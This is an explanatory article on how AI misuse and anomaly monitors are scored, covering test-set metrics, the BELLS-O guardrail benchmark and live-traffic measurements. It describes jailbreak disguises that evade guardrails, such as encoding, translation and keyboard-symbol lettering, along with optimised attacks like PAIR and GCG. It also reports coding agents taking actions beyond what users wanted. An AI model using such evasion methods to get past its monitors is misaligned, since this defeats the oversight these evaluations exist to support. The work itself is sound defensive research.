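# How to evaluate AI misuse and anomaly monitors on fixed, public test sets

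## What monitors do and how a test set scores them

An AI monitor is a classifier that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activity and flags some cases for blocking or review. Companies that offer large language models run monitors because safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, fails often enough that they need a second layer of defence. Some monitors are designed to detect people misusing the model, for instance to write malware, and others to detect abnormal behaviour by the model itself. The largest developers all use monitors. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that surveys current practice, notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each described how they screen live traffic, and that OpenAI runs misalignment monitoring on all tool-using work its model Astra does outside the company.

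Developers choosing between two monitors, and researchers who need to show that a new monitor improves on older ones, usually use a test set. This is a fixed collection of cases that someone has already labelled harmful or benign. Each monitor processes every case, and the evaluator compares its flags with the labels.

### What a monitor reads and what it puts out

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by its view (the part of the interaction it sees), its cadence (the points at which it makes a judgement) and a scoring function that turns what it sees into a suspicion score. In the paper's experiments, the score runs from 1 to 10 and is the average of several samples from a language model. Other monitors give a value between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold, and the monitor raises a flag when the score reaches it. Some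 monitors return only a verdict, which is simpler to use but gives the developer no threshold to adjust.

The simplest kind of monitor is the prompt filter. When someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, the filter scores the request before the model begins to answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic made by further training a small language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, on synthetic examples of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

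An output filter reads the reply instead. Suppose a user asks for a scene in a novel and the model has a character recite a usable recipe. The prompt reveals little, but a filter that reads the reply as the model produces it can detect the recipe and cut the reply off partway. Anthropic's earlier system paired a prompt filter with an output filter that saw only the reply. Because a reply can look innocent without the question, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then scores the growing reply in batches with the prompt still in view. The new system took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair because it used a larger language model to read the replies. The team later reduced the compute, partly by sending only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier.

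A probe reads neither text directly. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, a hidden state or activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word), and it does so again at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts that users send to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A user who asks for code to steal saved browser passwords should set the probe off; a user who asks how to protect them should not, though the two prompts share most of their words. The simplest probe they consider computes

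score = σ( (1/n) · Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b )

where xⱼ is the hidden state at token j, n is the number of tokens, w and b are weights that training supplies, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe thus gives every token a mark and averages the marks. In a very long prompt the average drowns a short harmful passage, so Kramár and colleagues also built probes that take the highest-scoring token or the highest-scoring short window. Probes are cheap because the model has computed the hidden states anyway. The best ones roughly matched a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of its cost, and when the team let the probe decide the clear cases and passed the middling 8% to Flash, the error fell below that of either alone, though with wide error bars.

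The fourth kind of monitor follows agents, which are language models that run in a loop and call tools to do things such as open files, run commands and send mail. A trace is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results in one run. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a fenced-off part of the computer, and must ask before it acts outside. A second agent, Auto-review, now answers most of those requests in place of the user. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, which Auto-review is designed not to cover, so nobody reviewed them. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three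 it stopped and asked the user.

### Known attacks and departures from the normal

Computer security divided monitoring into misuse detection and anomaly detection long before chatbots existed. Both are forms of intrusion detection, the practice of watching a computer or network for break-ins, and many systems of both kinds follow a general model that Dorothy Denning proposed in 1987. Misuse detection compares activity with descriptions of known attacks, much as a virus scanner compares files with a list of known viruses. Anomaly detection builds a profile of what a user or machine normally does, such as which commands an accountant types in a week, and raises an alarm when activity departs from that profile. It can catch attacks that nobody has described, which misuse detection tends to miss, but it also raises false alarms when behavior changes for harmless reasons, such as the accountant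 changing jobs.

The same division applies to AI systems, though less sharply. A misuse monitor for a language model seldom matches exact strings. Its developers train it on labelled examples or give it a written policy, and it can often recognise a harmful request in wording it never saw in training, but somebody still has to decide which kinds of harm to include. Guard models, for example, are language models trained to read a policy and answer "safe" or "unsafe". Pramod and colleagues tested several of them on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or a web page to make an agent do things its user never asked for. The guards had no category for this attack. All four examples above are misuse monitors in this sense, including Auto-review, which works from a list of harms such as leaking secrets, deleting data and weakening security settings.

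An anomaly monitor for an agent might learn what is normal from several months of ordinary traces. Suppose a coding agent has always edited files in one project and run the project's tests. One evening it opens a folder of passwords, and the next evening it translates the manual into Portuguese because its user has found a customer in Lisbon. A good anomaly monitor flags both as departures from normal, but only the first gives cause for worry. Harmful use can also be normal for an account, as when a fraudster has used a chatbot to write phishing letters since the day he opened his.

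Whoever builds a test set must decide whether its labels mark harm or abnormality, because that choice affects a monitor's score. The flag on the Portuguese manual counts as a mistake if the labels mark harm, but as a success if they mark abnormality.

### Rates and precision

For example, a public test set might contain 200 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts. Misuse monitor A flags 182 of the attacks, misuse monitor B flags 176, and each flags 10 of the benign prompts. Each monitor's result on a case is one of four types: a true positive (TP) is an attack that the monitor flags, a false negative (FN) is an attack that it misses, a false positive (FP) is a benign prompt that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a benign prompt that it does not flag. The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

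- Detection rate, also known as recall or the true-positive rate: TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks that the monitor flags.
- False-alarm rate, or false-positive rate: FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign cases that it flags.
- Precision: TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that are attacks.
- Prevalence, or the base rate: (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN), the share of all cases that are attacks.

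| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged (TP) | 182 | 176 |
| Attacks missed (FN) | 18 | 24 |
| Benign prompts flagged (FP) | 10 | 10 |
| Benign prompts let through (TN) | 990 | 990 |
| Detection rate | 182/200 = 91.0% | 176/200 = 88.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 10/1,000 = 1.0% | 10/1,000 = 1.0% |
| Precision | 182/192 = 94.8% | 176/186 = 94.6% |

The prevalence is 200/1,200, or 16.7%, for both monitors because it is a property of the test set. It is also arbitrary, since the builders could have collected 5,000 benign prompts as easily as 1,000. The extra prompts would not change the detection rate, which is calculated only from attacks, and the false-alarm rate would stay about the same if the new prompts resembled the old. Precision depends on both groups and falls as attacks become rarer. Pramod and colleagues therefore reject a popular summary score, F1 (the harmonic mean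 of precision and detection rate), because misuse is rare in the world but common in a benchmark built to study it.

Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that a monitor gets right, has a similar defect. A monitor that never flags anything would score 83.3% on the same set, so A's 97.7% and B's 97.2% are less impressive than they look.

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate can come from different cases. OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions to measure detection, so Trębacz and colleagues wrote synthetic ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% in three kinds of prompt injection. To measure the burden on users, the team used real requests, of which Auto-review approved 99.1%. The remaining 0.9% would be a false-alarm rate if all those requests were harmless. But the sample consisted of requests that users had approved, and the team warns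 that users approve commands they do not understand.

### Thresholds, the ROC curve and AUROC

Each rate in the table holds at one threshold. If B's developers lowered its threshold, B would catch more attacks, perhaps more than A, but would also raise more false alarms. A and B can be compared directly here only because both raise exactly 10 false alarms.

Published papers set the threshold in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds at which their classifiers flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with a chatbot. Pramod and colleagues report detection with false alarms capped at 10%, a hundred times as permissive. Kramár and colleagues did not fix a rate, and instead minimised a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms. Each approach may suit its purpose, but their detection rates are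 not directly comparable.

One way round the choice is to try every threshold. Start with a threshold so high that the monitor flags nothing, lower it step by step, and at each step plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. The line that results is the ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic, a name left over from radar). It runs from the corner where the monitor flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything, and a better monitor has a curve that climbs more steeply at the start. The area under it, AUROC or simply AUC, condenses the curve into one number:

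AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ · P(s⁺ = s⁻)

where s⁺ is the score of a random attack and s⁻ the score of a random benign case. It is the chance that the attack gets the higher score, with ties counting half. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and four benign prompts score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve pairs of an attack and a benign prompt. The first attack outscores all four benign prompts and the other two outscore three each, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. A coin would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. For A and B the calculation would run over 200,000 pairs, and it would need their scores, which the counts in the table do not supply.

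AUROC can be computed without choosing a threshold, but it doesn't show how many attacks a monitor catches at a given false-alarm rate, which is what a developer most wants to know. A monitor that scores 90% of attacks above every benign prompt and the other 10% below every benign prompt has an AUROC of 0.9, and it catches 90% of attacks with no false alarms. A monitor that scores 10% of benign prompts above every attack and the rest below every attack also has an AUROC of 0.9, but it catches no attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

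AUROC can also stay the same while a monitor in use gets worse. If an update to the underlying model raised every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC would not change, but more benign prompts would cross the old threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports a similar effect in probes. After ordinary model updates, the false-alarm rate at a frozen threshold shifted, while AUROC changed little.

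### Hold-out tests and cross-validation

A monitor may simply have memorised the cases it saw during training, so the test needs cases it has not seen. In a hold-out test, the developer sets these aside at the start. Suppose the data consist of 6,000 prompts, 1,000 of them attacks. The developer shuffles them, keeps a fifth (200 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts) as the test set and trains the monitor on the other 4,800. If the monitor needs a threshold, the developer first takes a validation set out of the 4,800 and chooses the threshold on that, because tuning it on the test set would fit the monitor to the test. The developer then runs the finished monitor on the test set once. Kramár and colleagues went further than this procedure requires. Their three sets shared no prompts, and they also drew the test prompts from different distributions, such as longer conversations.

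A single split wastes data, and its score depends on how the cases happened to be shuffled. Cross-validation uses every case as a test case. With k = 5 and the same 6,000 prompts, it works as follows.

1. Shuffle the prompts and divide them into five equal parts, or folds, with the same share of attacks in each: 200 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts.
2. Train a monitor on folds 2 to 5 and score it on fold 1.
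3. Train a fresh monitor on folds 1, 3, 4 and 5 and score it on fold 2, and continue until each fold has served once as the test.
4. Average the five results, or pool the predictions for all 6,000 prompts and compute the rates from the pool.

The result describes the training method more than it describes any one monitor, because five monitors contributed to it and the developer will probably deploy a sixth, trained on all the data.

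In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a probe on prompts from 18 datasets, some of attacks, some benign and some mixed. Its AUROC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on held-out test sets. One would expect these figures to be close, because both methods draw training and test cases from the same sources, so both measure roughly how well the probe does on further prompts from datasets it was trained on. When Fomin instead held out each whole dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUROC was 0.912.

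A fixed public test set serves as a hold-out set for the whole field, provided that nobody has trained on it. For example, monitor A might catch six more attacks than monitor B on a set of 1,200 old prompts, with the same number of false alarms. That gap may or may not exceed what chance would produce. Some developers might take the result as good evidence that A is the better monitor in use, since both were tested on the same cases under the same rules and anyone can repeat the test. Others might conclude that it describes little beyond those prompts, and that only live traffic, and attackers who change their methods once they meet the monitor, can show which one to deploy.

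## The case for comparing monitors on fixed public test sets

A company that wants to buy a monitor will find plenty of vendors' figures but little way to compare them. One vendor may report detection rates on attacks it collected itself, and another may report accuracy on customer traffic that outsiders can't see. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) argue in *BELLS-O* that a buyer facing dozens of products has no reliable basis for choosing. They favour the usual approach in machine learning, which is to run every system on the same cases under the same rules and release the cases for others to use.

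If monitor A catches 91% of one collection of attacks and monitor B catches 88% of another, B's collection may have been harder. Testing both monitors on the same set rules out that explanation. The monitors will also agree on most of the cases, so anyone can read the few on which they differ and judge which monitor was right.

A shared set also prevents vendors from choosing the test data. A company that sells guardrails (monitors that filter a model's inputs and outputs) produced the AI Guardrails Index, a 2025 comparison of 24 systems. Waibl and colleagues point out that the company's own products rank first in most of the index's categories. The ranking may be fair, but few buyers would trust it without an independent check.

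Outsiders can also repeat the test. Waibl and colleagues released their code and, to researchers who apply for access, their data. They also repeated part of the work themselves about six months after a first run. Of the 22 systems they had already tested on harmful requests, 17 came within 1.2 percentage points of their earlier detection rates. ThinkGuard's rate rose by 9 points and ShieldGemma's fell by 6.5, although the team ran both on rented hardware, where no vendor could have altered them. The team's set-up had presumably changed, which suggests that a repeatable test needs fixed software and settings as well as fixed prompts.

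### Whether the order of systems lasts

A public test set may still rank monitors correctly even if people have tuned their systems to it and every score is too high. A buyer choosing between two monitors mainly needs to know which is better. The best evidence that rankings can hold up in this way comes from image classifiers.

For years researchers compared image classifiers on the same test images from two collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new CIFAR-10 test images, matching the original set as closely as they could, and found that accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), the same team rebuilt both test sets following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11%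 to 14% on ImageNet, but the order of the models stayed almost exactly the same.

The gaps between models widened on the new images. Plotting new accuracy against old gave nearly a straight line, with a slope of 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, so a model that led another by one point on the old CIFAR-10 images led by about 1.7 points on the new ones. This is evidence against tuning as the cause of the drop, because if years of tuning had inflated the scores, the most recent models should have lost the most, and they lost the least. Recht and colleagues concluded that the classifiers were sensitive to tiny natural differences between the old and new images.

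Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked directly for the effects of tuning. Kaggle, a website that hosts data competitions, randomly splits each test set in two. Contestants can submit repeatedly and see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but their scores on the private part, which stay hidden until the end, decide the winner. A model fitted to the public part should therefore score worse on the private part. The team compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

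The public and private scores mostly agreed. In the four largest of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, one of which drew 35,247 submissions, the two scores rose together, and even among the top tenth of submissions they differed by only about one point. Five of the 34 showed larger gaps, but one of these had split its data unevenly and the others had very small test sets, such as 90 examples or recordings from seven people. There were still more gaps than chance alone would produce, especially among the top submissions, so some tuning to the public part probably took place, though too little to overturn the results. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later survey of the site, likewise reports that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though with considerable variance.

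However, Roelofs and colleagues measured scores and deliberately did not study rankings. When hundreds of contestants have nearly the same score, a little noise can change their order even if no one has overfitted. Monitors have the same problem, because the leading ones often score within two points of each other. The image studies show that rankings hold across models of widely different quality, but this is less helpful to a buyer choosing among the top three.

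None of this evidence is about monitors. The new pictures were collected by the same procedure as the old ones, and Kaggle's two parts were random splits of the same data, whereas some of a monitor's future cases will come from people trying to evade it. Monitors' rankings sometimes change from one dataset to another. Their test sets are also small. Roelofs and colleagues suggest, based on the competitions scored on accuracy, that 10,000 examples is a reasonable minimum to protect against tuning to the test set, and the main moderation set in BELLS-O has 1,400.

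### How BELLS-O was built

Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez published GuardBench, the first independent public benchmark of guardrails, in 2024. It pooled 40 existing safety datasets, but it predates most of the monitors now on sale and doesn't report their speed or cost. BELLS-O reports both and covers 33 systems from 17 developers. Waibl and two colleagues, none of whom sells guardrails, believe it is the widest comparison yet.

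The team tested two kinds of system. Specialised guardrails are models, usually small, that a developer has trained to detect harm or attacks. The others are general-purpose language models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team simply asked to answer 1 if a text was harmful and 0 if it was benign. The team tested content moderation (spotting harmful requests and replies) separately from the detection of jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training) and prompt injection.

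For requests, BELLS-O has 100 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories, from chemical weapons to plagiarism, and 300 benign prompts. In most categories, the team wrote 30 of the 100 harmful prompts, took 40 from existing datasets and had an uncensored language model write the other 30. Two authors approved every prompt. For replies, the same model answered the benign prompts and the harmful prompts in ten of the categories, giving 1,300 prompt-reply pairs. The team checked these less thoroughly. One author read 200 of the 1,000 harmful pairs, and no independent raters took part. The team also left out borderline prompts, so BELLS-O measures false alarms only on plainly innocent text, and its false-alarm rates are probably lower than a company would see in use.

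To make jailbreaks, the team disguised 720 of the requests, 100 of them benign, using 13 techniques that included encoding the text, translating it into a language such as Zulu, and burying it among harmless questions. This produced 6,406 prompts. A second collection, BET, combines several disguises in each prompt. It has 9,069 prompts, all derived from ten harmful requests and one benign request, so a monitor's false-alarm rate on BET depends on how it treats a single sentence. The team also used four public datasets from other researchers, two of jailbreaks and two of prompt injections.

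In the first trial, Mistral's small general model, Ministral 3B, caught about 97% of the harmful requests and easily outperformed the other systems. Waibl and colleagues suspected that the synthetic prompts contained some regularity in the writing that a related model could pick up, because the uncensored model that had written them was itself a modified Mistral model. So they trained another model to make Mistral's phrasing closer to human writing and ran the 380 synthetic prompts through it. Ministral's overall detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Since only those 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts had changed, Ministral's detection rate on them must have fallen by roughly nine points.

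This is a good argument for testing many systems on one set, because nobody could have distinguished the effect of a fingerprint from skill by testing Mistral's model alone. The repair may be incomplete. The team could not determine whether it had removed the fingerprint or only weakened it, and all the replies are synthetic, so there is no human-written text to compare them with. A different bias may remain in the requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 helped to select the synthetic prompts and was also one of the systems tested. It caught 77.4% of the synthetic prompts and 57.8% of the rest, by far the largest gap of any system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second largest.

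### Detection, false alarms, speed and cost

The team ran almost every system five times on content moderation. Accuracy barely differed between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0074. Most of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of prompts. The team reports it as a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. A monitor that raised no false alarms on the 300 benign prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.3%. The jailbreak and injection figures come from a single run, and the team assumes, but has not checked, that they are equally stable.

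The table lists some of the leading systems for each task, with 95% intervals for detection in brackets. For jailbreaks and prompt injection, the time and cost are averages over both tasks.

| Task | System | Kind | Detection | False alarms | Seconds per prompt | Dollars per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | specialised | 94.9% (93.4–96.1) | 0.0% | 0.19 | 0.129 |
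| | gpt-oss-120b | general | 93.5% (91.9–94.9) | 0.3% | 0.72 | 0.064 |
| Harmful replies | Ministral 3B | general | 96.1% (94.7–97.1) | 6.9% | 0.44 | 0.014 |
| | Qwen3Guard 8B | specialised | 95.8% (94.4–96.9) | 0.0% | 0.13 | 0.086 |
| | GPT-5.2 | general | 95.4% (93.9–96.5) | 0.0% | 1.12 | 0.950 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | specialised | 95.3% (94.9–95.7) | 81.9% | 0.21 | free tier |
| | GPT-5.2 | general | 90.5% (89.2–91.9) | 15.9% | 1.25 | 1.049 |
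| | GPT-5 mini | general | 81.5% (80.1–83.0) | 7.6% | 0.95 | 0.105 |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | specialised | 95.6% (93.8–97.3) | 14.4% | 0.21 | free tier |
| | PIGuard | specialised | 92.1% (89.8–94.3) | 0.3% | 0.21 | 0.066 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | general | 69.2% (65.8–72.6) | 2.6% | 2.46 | 0.136 |

On content moderation, the best specialised and general systems detect about equally well, and the team found no significant difference between the two kinds in its leading group. The median specialised guardrail is about five times as fast as the median general system. Cost is harder to compare because it depends on how a company runs the model. For example, Qwen3Guard costs 12.9 cents per thousand requests when it handles them one at a time and 0.4 cents in large batches.

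General models do better than specialised guardrails on jailbreaks. Lakera Guard catches the most jailbreaks, but it also flags 81.9% of the benign requests that Waibl and colleagues disguised as jailbreaks. The median false-alarm rate on such requests is 50.4% for specialised guardrails and 14.2% for general models. Waibl and colleagues conclude that the specialised guardrails react more to the disguise than to the request inside it. They label a harmless request as harmless even when it is disguised, but a company that wants to know about every jailbreak attempt would count many of those flags as correct. When they drew the request in large letters made of keyboard symbols, 17 of the 19 systems caught less than half of the jailbreaks.

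Newer and larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more jailbreaks. For instance, GPT-5.2 flagged 15.9% of the benign prompts and caught 90.5% of the jailbreaks, while GPT-5.4 flagged 12.5% and caught 86.4%.

Two specialised guardrails lead on prompt injection, largely because of one dataset. On the collection from the company deepset, PIGuard catches 85.2% of injections and GPT-5.2 only 36.5%; on the other collection, they catch 99.0% and 96.0%. Many of the deepset injections try to make the model do something fairly harmless, but the team had asked the general models about harm, so a correct answer of "not harmful" counted as a miss.

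Giving every general model the same question stops the evaluator from favouring one of them, but the question may still suit some models better than others. In a separate trial on the harmful and benign requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 74.5% right with the short question and 84.5% with a longer one, while GPT-5.2 fell from 93.9% to 86.1%. Scores also depend on how the evaluator treats odd replies. When Anthropic's own filter stopped Claude from answering, the team counted that as a flag, which gave Sonnet 4.6 a false-alarm rate of 14.4% on jailbreaks. Without those cases, the rate would have been 3.5%. A public benchmark cannot avoid such choices, but it lets other people see them and recalculate the scores.

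### Why the 2025 study came out differently

BELLS-O is the successor to a study that reached a blunter conclusion. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared five specialised products with six general models, among them GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ranked every general model above every specialised one. The "bitter lesson" is the observation that general methods with a lot of computing power tend to beat hand-made, specialised ones. The study combined its results into one number:

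BELLS score = ¼ · D₁ + ¼ · D₂ + ½ · (1 − F)

where D₁ is the detection rate on harmful requests in a jailbreak disguise, D₂ the detection rate on plain harmful requests and F the false-alarm rate on plain benign ones. GPT-4 came first with 0.926. The best specialised product, NVIDIA's NeMo, had 0.820, just behind the last of the general models at 0.825 and well within the margin of error. NeMo is also an awkward example of a specialised system, since it worked by putting an elaborate prompt to GPT-3.5.

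BELLS-O confirms the general models' advantage on jailbreaks but not on content moderation. The older study did not test prompt injection separately. Mariaccia is an author of both studies, but the systems, data and scoring all changed between them.

The change of systems probably mattered most. Two of the five products in 2025, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, were jailbreak detectors, but Mariaccia and colleagues also tested them on plain harmful requests because a real filter must handle both. LLM Guard caught at most 3.3% of the plain requests in any category. BELLS-O tests specialised guardrails only on the task they were made for, and its moderation group includes strong guard models, such as Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, that the older study did not include. Llama Guard 4, which was tested on moderation in both studies, caught about 63% of the harmful requests in 2025, averaged over the categories,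 and 70.4% in BELLS-O, about 24 points behind Qwen3Guard.

The new data seem to explain less. In 2025 GPT-4 did the first round of labelling, which Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge may have given it a slight advantage. But BELLS-O drops the older set's category of harmful requests for expert advice, which should have helped the general models. Lakera Guard caught 43.3% of those requests, and no general model caught more than 30%. Qwen3Guard still leads on the 300 prompts that the BELLS-O authors wrote themselves, with 91.0%, followed by Ministral 3B with 89.7% and gpt-oss-120b with 88.9%. If the newer guard models had an advantage from training on the public datasets from which BELLS-O borrowed, they should fall behind on these prompts.

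How much of the old conclusion still holds depends on the scoring. BELLS-O ranks systems separately on each task, while the older score rewards a single system that does well on all of them. Lakera Guard is the only specialised product that BELLS-O ran on both moderation and jailbreaks, so one can put its new results into the old formula: ¼ · 0.953 + ¼ · 0.896 + ½ · (1 − 0.203) = 0.86. The same sum for GPT-5.2 gives 0.95. The prompts differ from those of 2025 and the comparison is rough, but it again favours the general model. A company that wants one monitor for every kind of misuse might still prefer a general model, but a company willing to run a separate monitor for each task has less reason to. Running the newer systems on the 2025 prompts could settle more of this. Mariaccia and colleagues kept most of those prompts private, partly to stop vendors from gaming the benchmark, so researchers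 have to ask for them.

### Test sets made for a different purpose

Vendors and researchers also score guardrails on benchmarks built for other purposes. HarmBench, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, is the best-known example. It measures whether a language model refuses 510 kinds of harmful request when attackers use various methods to make it comply. An evaluator can instead give HarmBench's attack prompts to a guardrail and count how many it flags. Waibl and colleagues object to using HarmBench, JailbreakBench and SORRY-Bench this way.

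Waibl and colleagues object mainly to how such prompts are made. In a method called PAIR, one language model writes a jailbreak, tries it on a target model, and repeatedly rewrites it based on the target's answers. In another, GCG, a program uses the target's internal gradients to find a string of near-gibberish that makes it comply. Both methods fit the prompts to one target. If an attacker refines a prompt against a Llama model until it works, a guardrail built on Llama may well be fooled too, while a guardrail built on another company's model may flag it at once. The difference would be little evidence of which guardrail is better at recognising harm. They call this problem target-model contamination.

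The scoring of refusal benchmarks does not suit guardrails either. A refusal benchmark counts an attack as successful if the target gives a harmful answer, but a guardrail should flag a dangerous request whether or not the attack would have worked. If a collection contains only harmful requests, it cannot be used to measure the false-alarm rate, so a guardrail that flagged everything would get the top score.

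The objection is strongest for optimised attacks and much weaker for plain requests. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful whichever model receives it, and BELLS-O borrows plain prompts from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench after checking each by hand. BELLS-O's own jailbreaks exclude the kind that a program optimises against a particular model, though the 2025 study had included 60 made with PAIR. This exclusion keeps the comparison between guardrails fair, but the resulting jailbreak ranking gives little idea of how well a guardrail detects optimised attacks.

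## The case for testing on live traffic and against attackers who adapt

BELLS-O contains no borderline prompts and no attacks that a program optimised against a particular model, but a monitor in use will have to handle both. Some critics of fixed test sets argue that developers must test a monitor on the traffic it will see, because real users make innocent requests that no benchmark author would think to include. Others argue that attackers change their methods once a monitor starts stopping them, so a collection of past attacks understates the risk. These problems are separate, because a company with no hostile users would still have to worry about false alarms, and even a perfect sample of last month's traffic would include no attacks devised since then.

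### Intrusion detectors that hardly anyone ran

By 2010, researchers had spent years using machine learning to build anomaly detectors for computer networks, yet few organisations used them. Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked in *Outside the Closed World* why the same methods did so much better in other fields. They concluded that finding attacks is a fundamentally different task, and gave five reasons.

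Machine learning is better at recognising what resembles known examples than at spotting something new. A spam filter learns from thousands of spam and ordinary messages, then classifies each new message by which group it more closely resembles. An anomaly detector learns only from examples of ordinary activity. If it treats anything unlike those examples as suspicious, it assumes that they cover all ordinary activity. This assumption is the "closed world" of the title.

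Mistakes also have unusually serious consequences. An online shop loses almost nothing by recommending the wrong book, but each false alarm from an intrusion detector takes up an analyst's time, and one missed attack can do serious damage. Attacks are also rare. On a network with a million events a day, a detector that wrongly flags one event in a thousand will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, while there may be only two or three real attacks.

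Normal traffic varies widely between networks and from hour to hour. A profile of a university's network in term time may not fit the same university in August, and is even less likely to fit a bank, so a good result on one network's data is weak evidence that a monitor will work on another.

Even a correct flag may be of little use, because the person on duty still has to work out whether the unusual event is a problem and what to do about it. That depends on local policy; file-sharing, for example, may be acceptable on a campus and forbidden in a company. Testing on a labelled set doesn't measure this difficulty, since whoever labelled it has already decided which events count as attacks.

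Finally, good test data are scarce. Network traffic is full of private information, so its owners rarely release it, and researchers had relied on a few public datasets, including the much-criticised DARPA data. Sommer and Paxson wanted evaluators to find out what a detector was responding to, and thought the most convincing test was to let operators run it on their own networks.

The argument about novelty applies mainly to anomaly monitors, since misuse monitors look for known kinds of harm. The argument about meaning is somewhat weaker than it was in 2010, because a language model used as a monitor can give a reason for its flag. The points about cost, variety and data apply to both kinds of monitor much as they did to intrusion detectors.

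### Refusal rates on production traffic

AI developers can test on live traffic, which most of those researchers could not do, because the traffic is their own. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the first paper on Anthropic's filters, used a random sample of 5,000 conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai to compare refusals with and without a pair of filters for chemical weapons. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations in the sample.

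Human testers had attacked an earlier prototype, not this later version. The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which was too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues tested the later version on an automated collection of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that differed from those in its training data, and the guarded model blocked more than 95% of them. The paper therefore reports a long test by people who could adapt and a test on live traffic, but the two tests were of different systems.

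Cunningham and colleagues used a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores live traffic without acting on it. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, their final system would have refused 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is about a third lower than the 0.073% they measured on production traffic for their own version of Sharma and colleagues' earlier system. Two intermediate versions had lower rates than the final system, 0.038% and 0.036%. Cunningham and colleagues also compared their 0.05% with the 0.38% in Sharma and colleagues' paper, a nearly eightfold difference. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, which can contain many queries, and used a different filter on different traffic.

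None of these figures is strictly a false-alarm rate, because nobody had labelled all the traffic. What a developer observes is

flag rate = π · D + (1 − π) · F

where π is the prevalence of harmful queries, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags in a million queries, and those 500 might be mostly harmful or mostly innocent. When harmful queries are rare, F can be at most about 0.05%, which is a useful ceiling on the burden on users. The figure gives almost no information about D.

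Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* tries to measure both false alarms and misses on real work. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and auto mode is a monitor that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic also collected 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and auto mode missed 17% of them, or about nine. It missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

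Anyone who accepts Sommer and Paxson's argument would expect this gap, although the synthetic cases also involved a different kind of harm. The 52 real cases leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic found the cases in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A company's own engineers also probably use a coding agent differently than its customers do.

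Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds evidence from customers. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A language model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10. Serious harm (7 or more) that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions themselves and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure the rate of harm in ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

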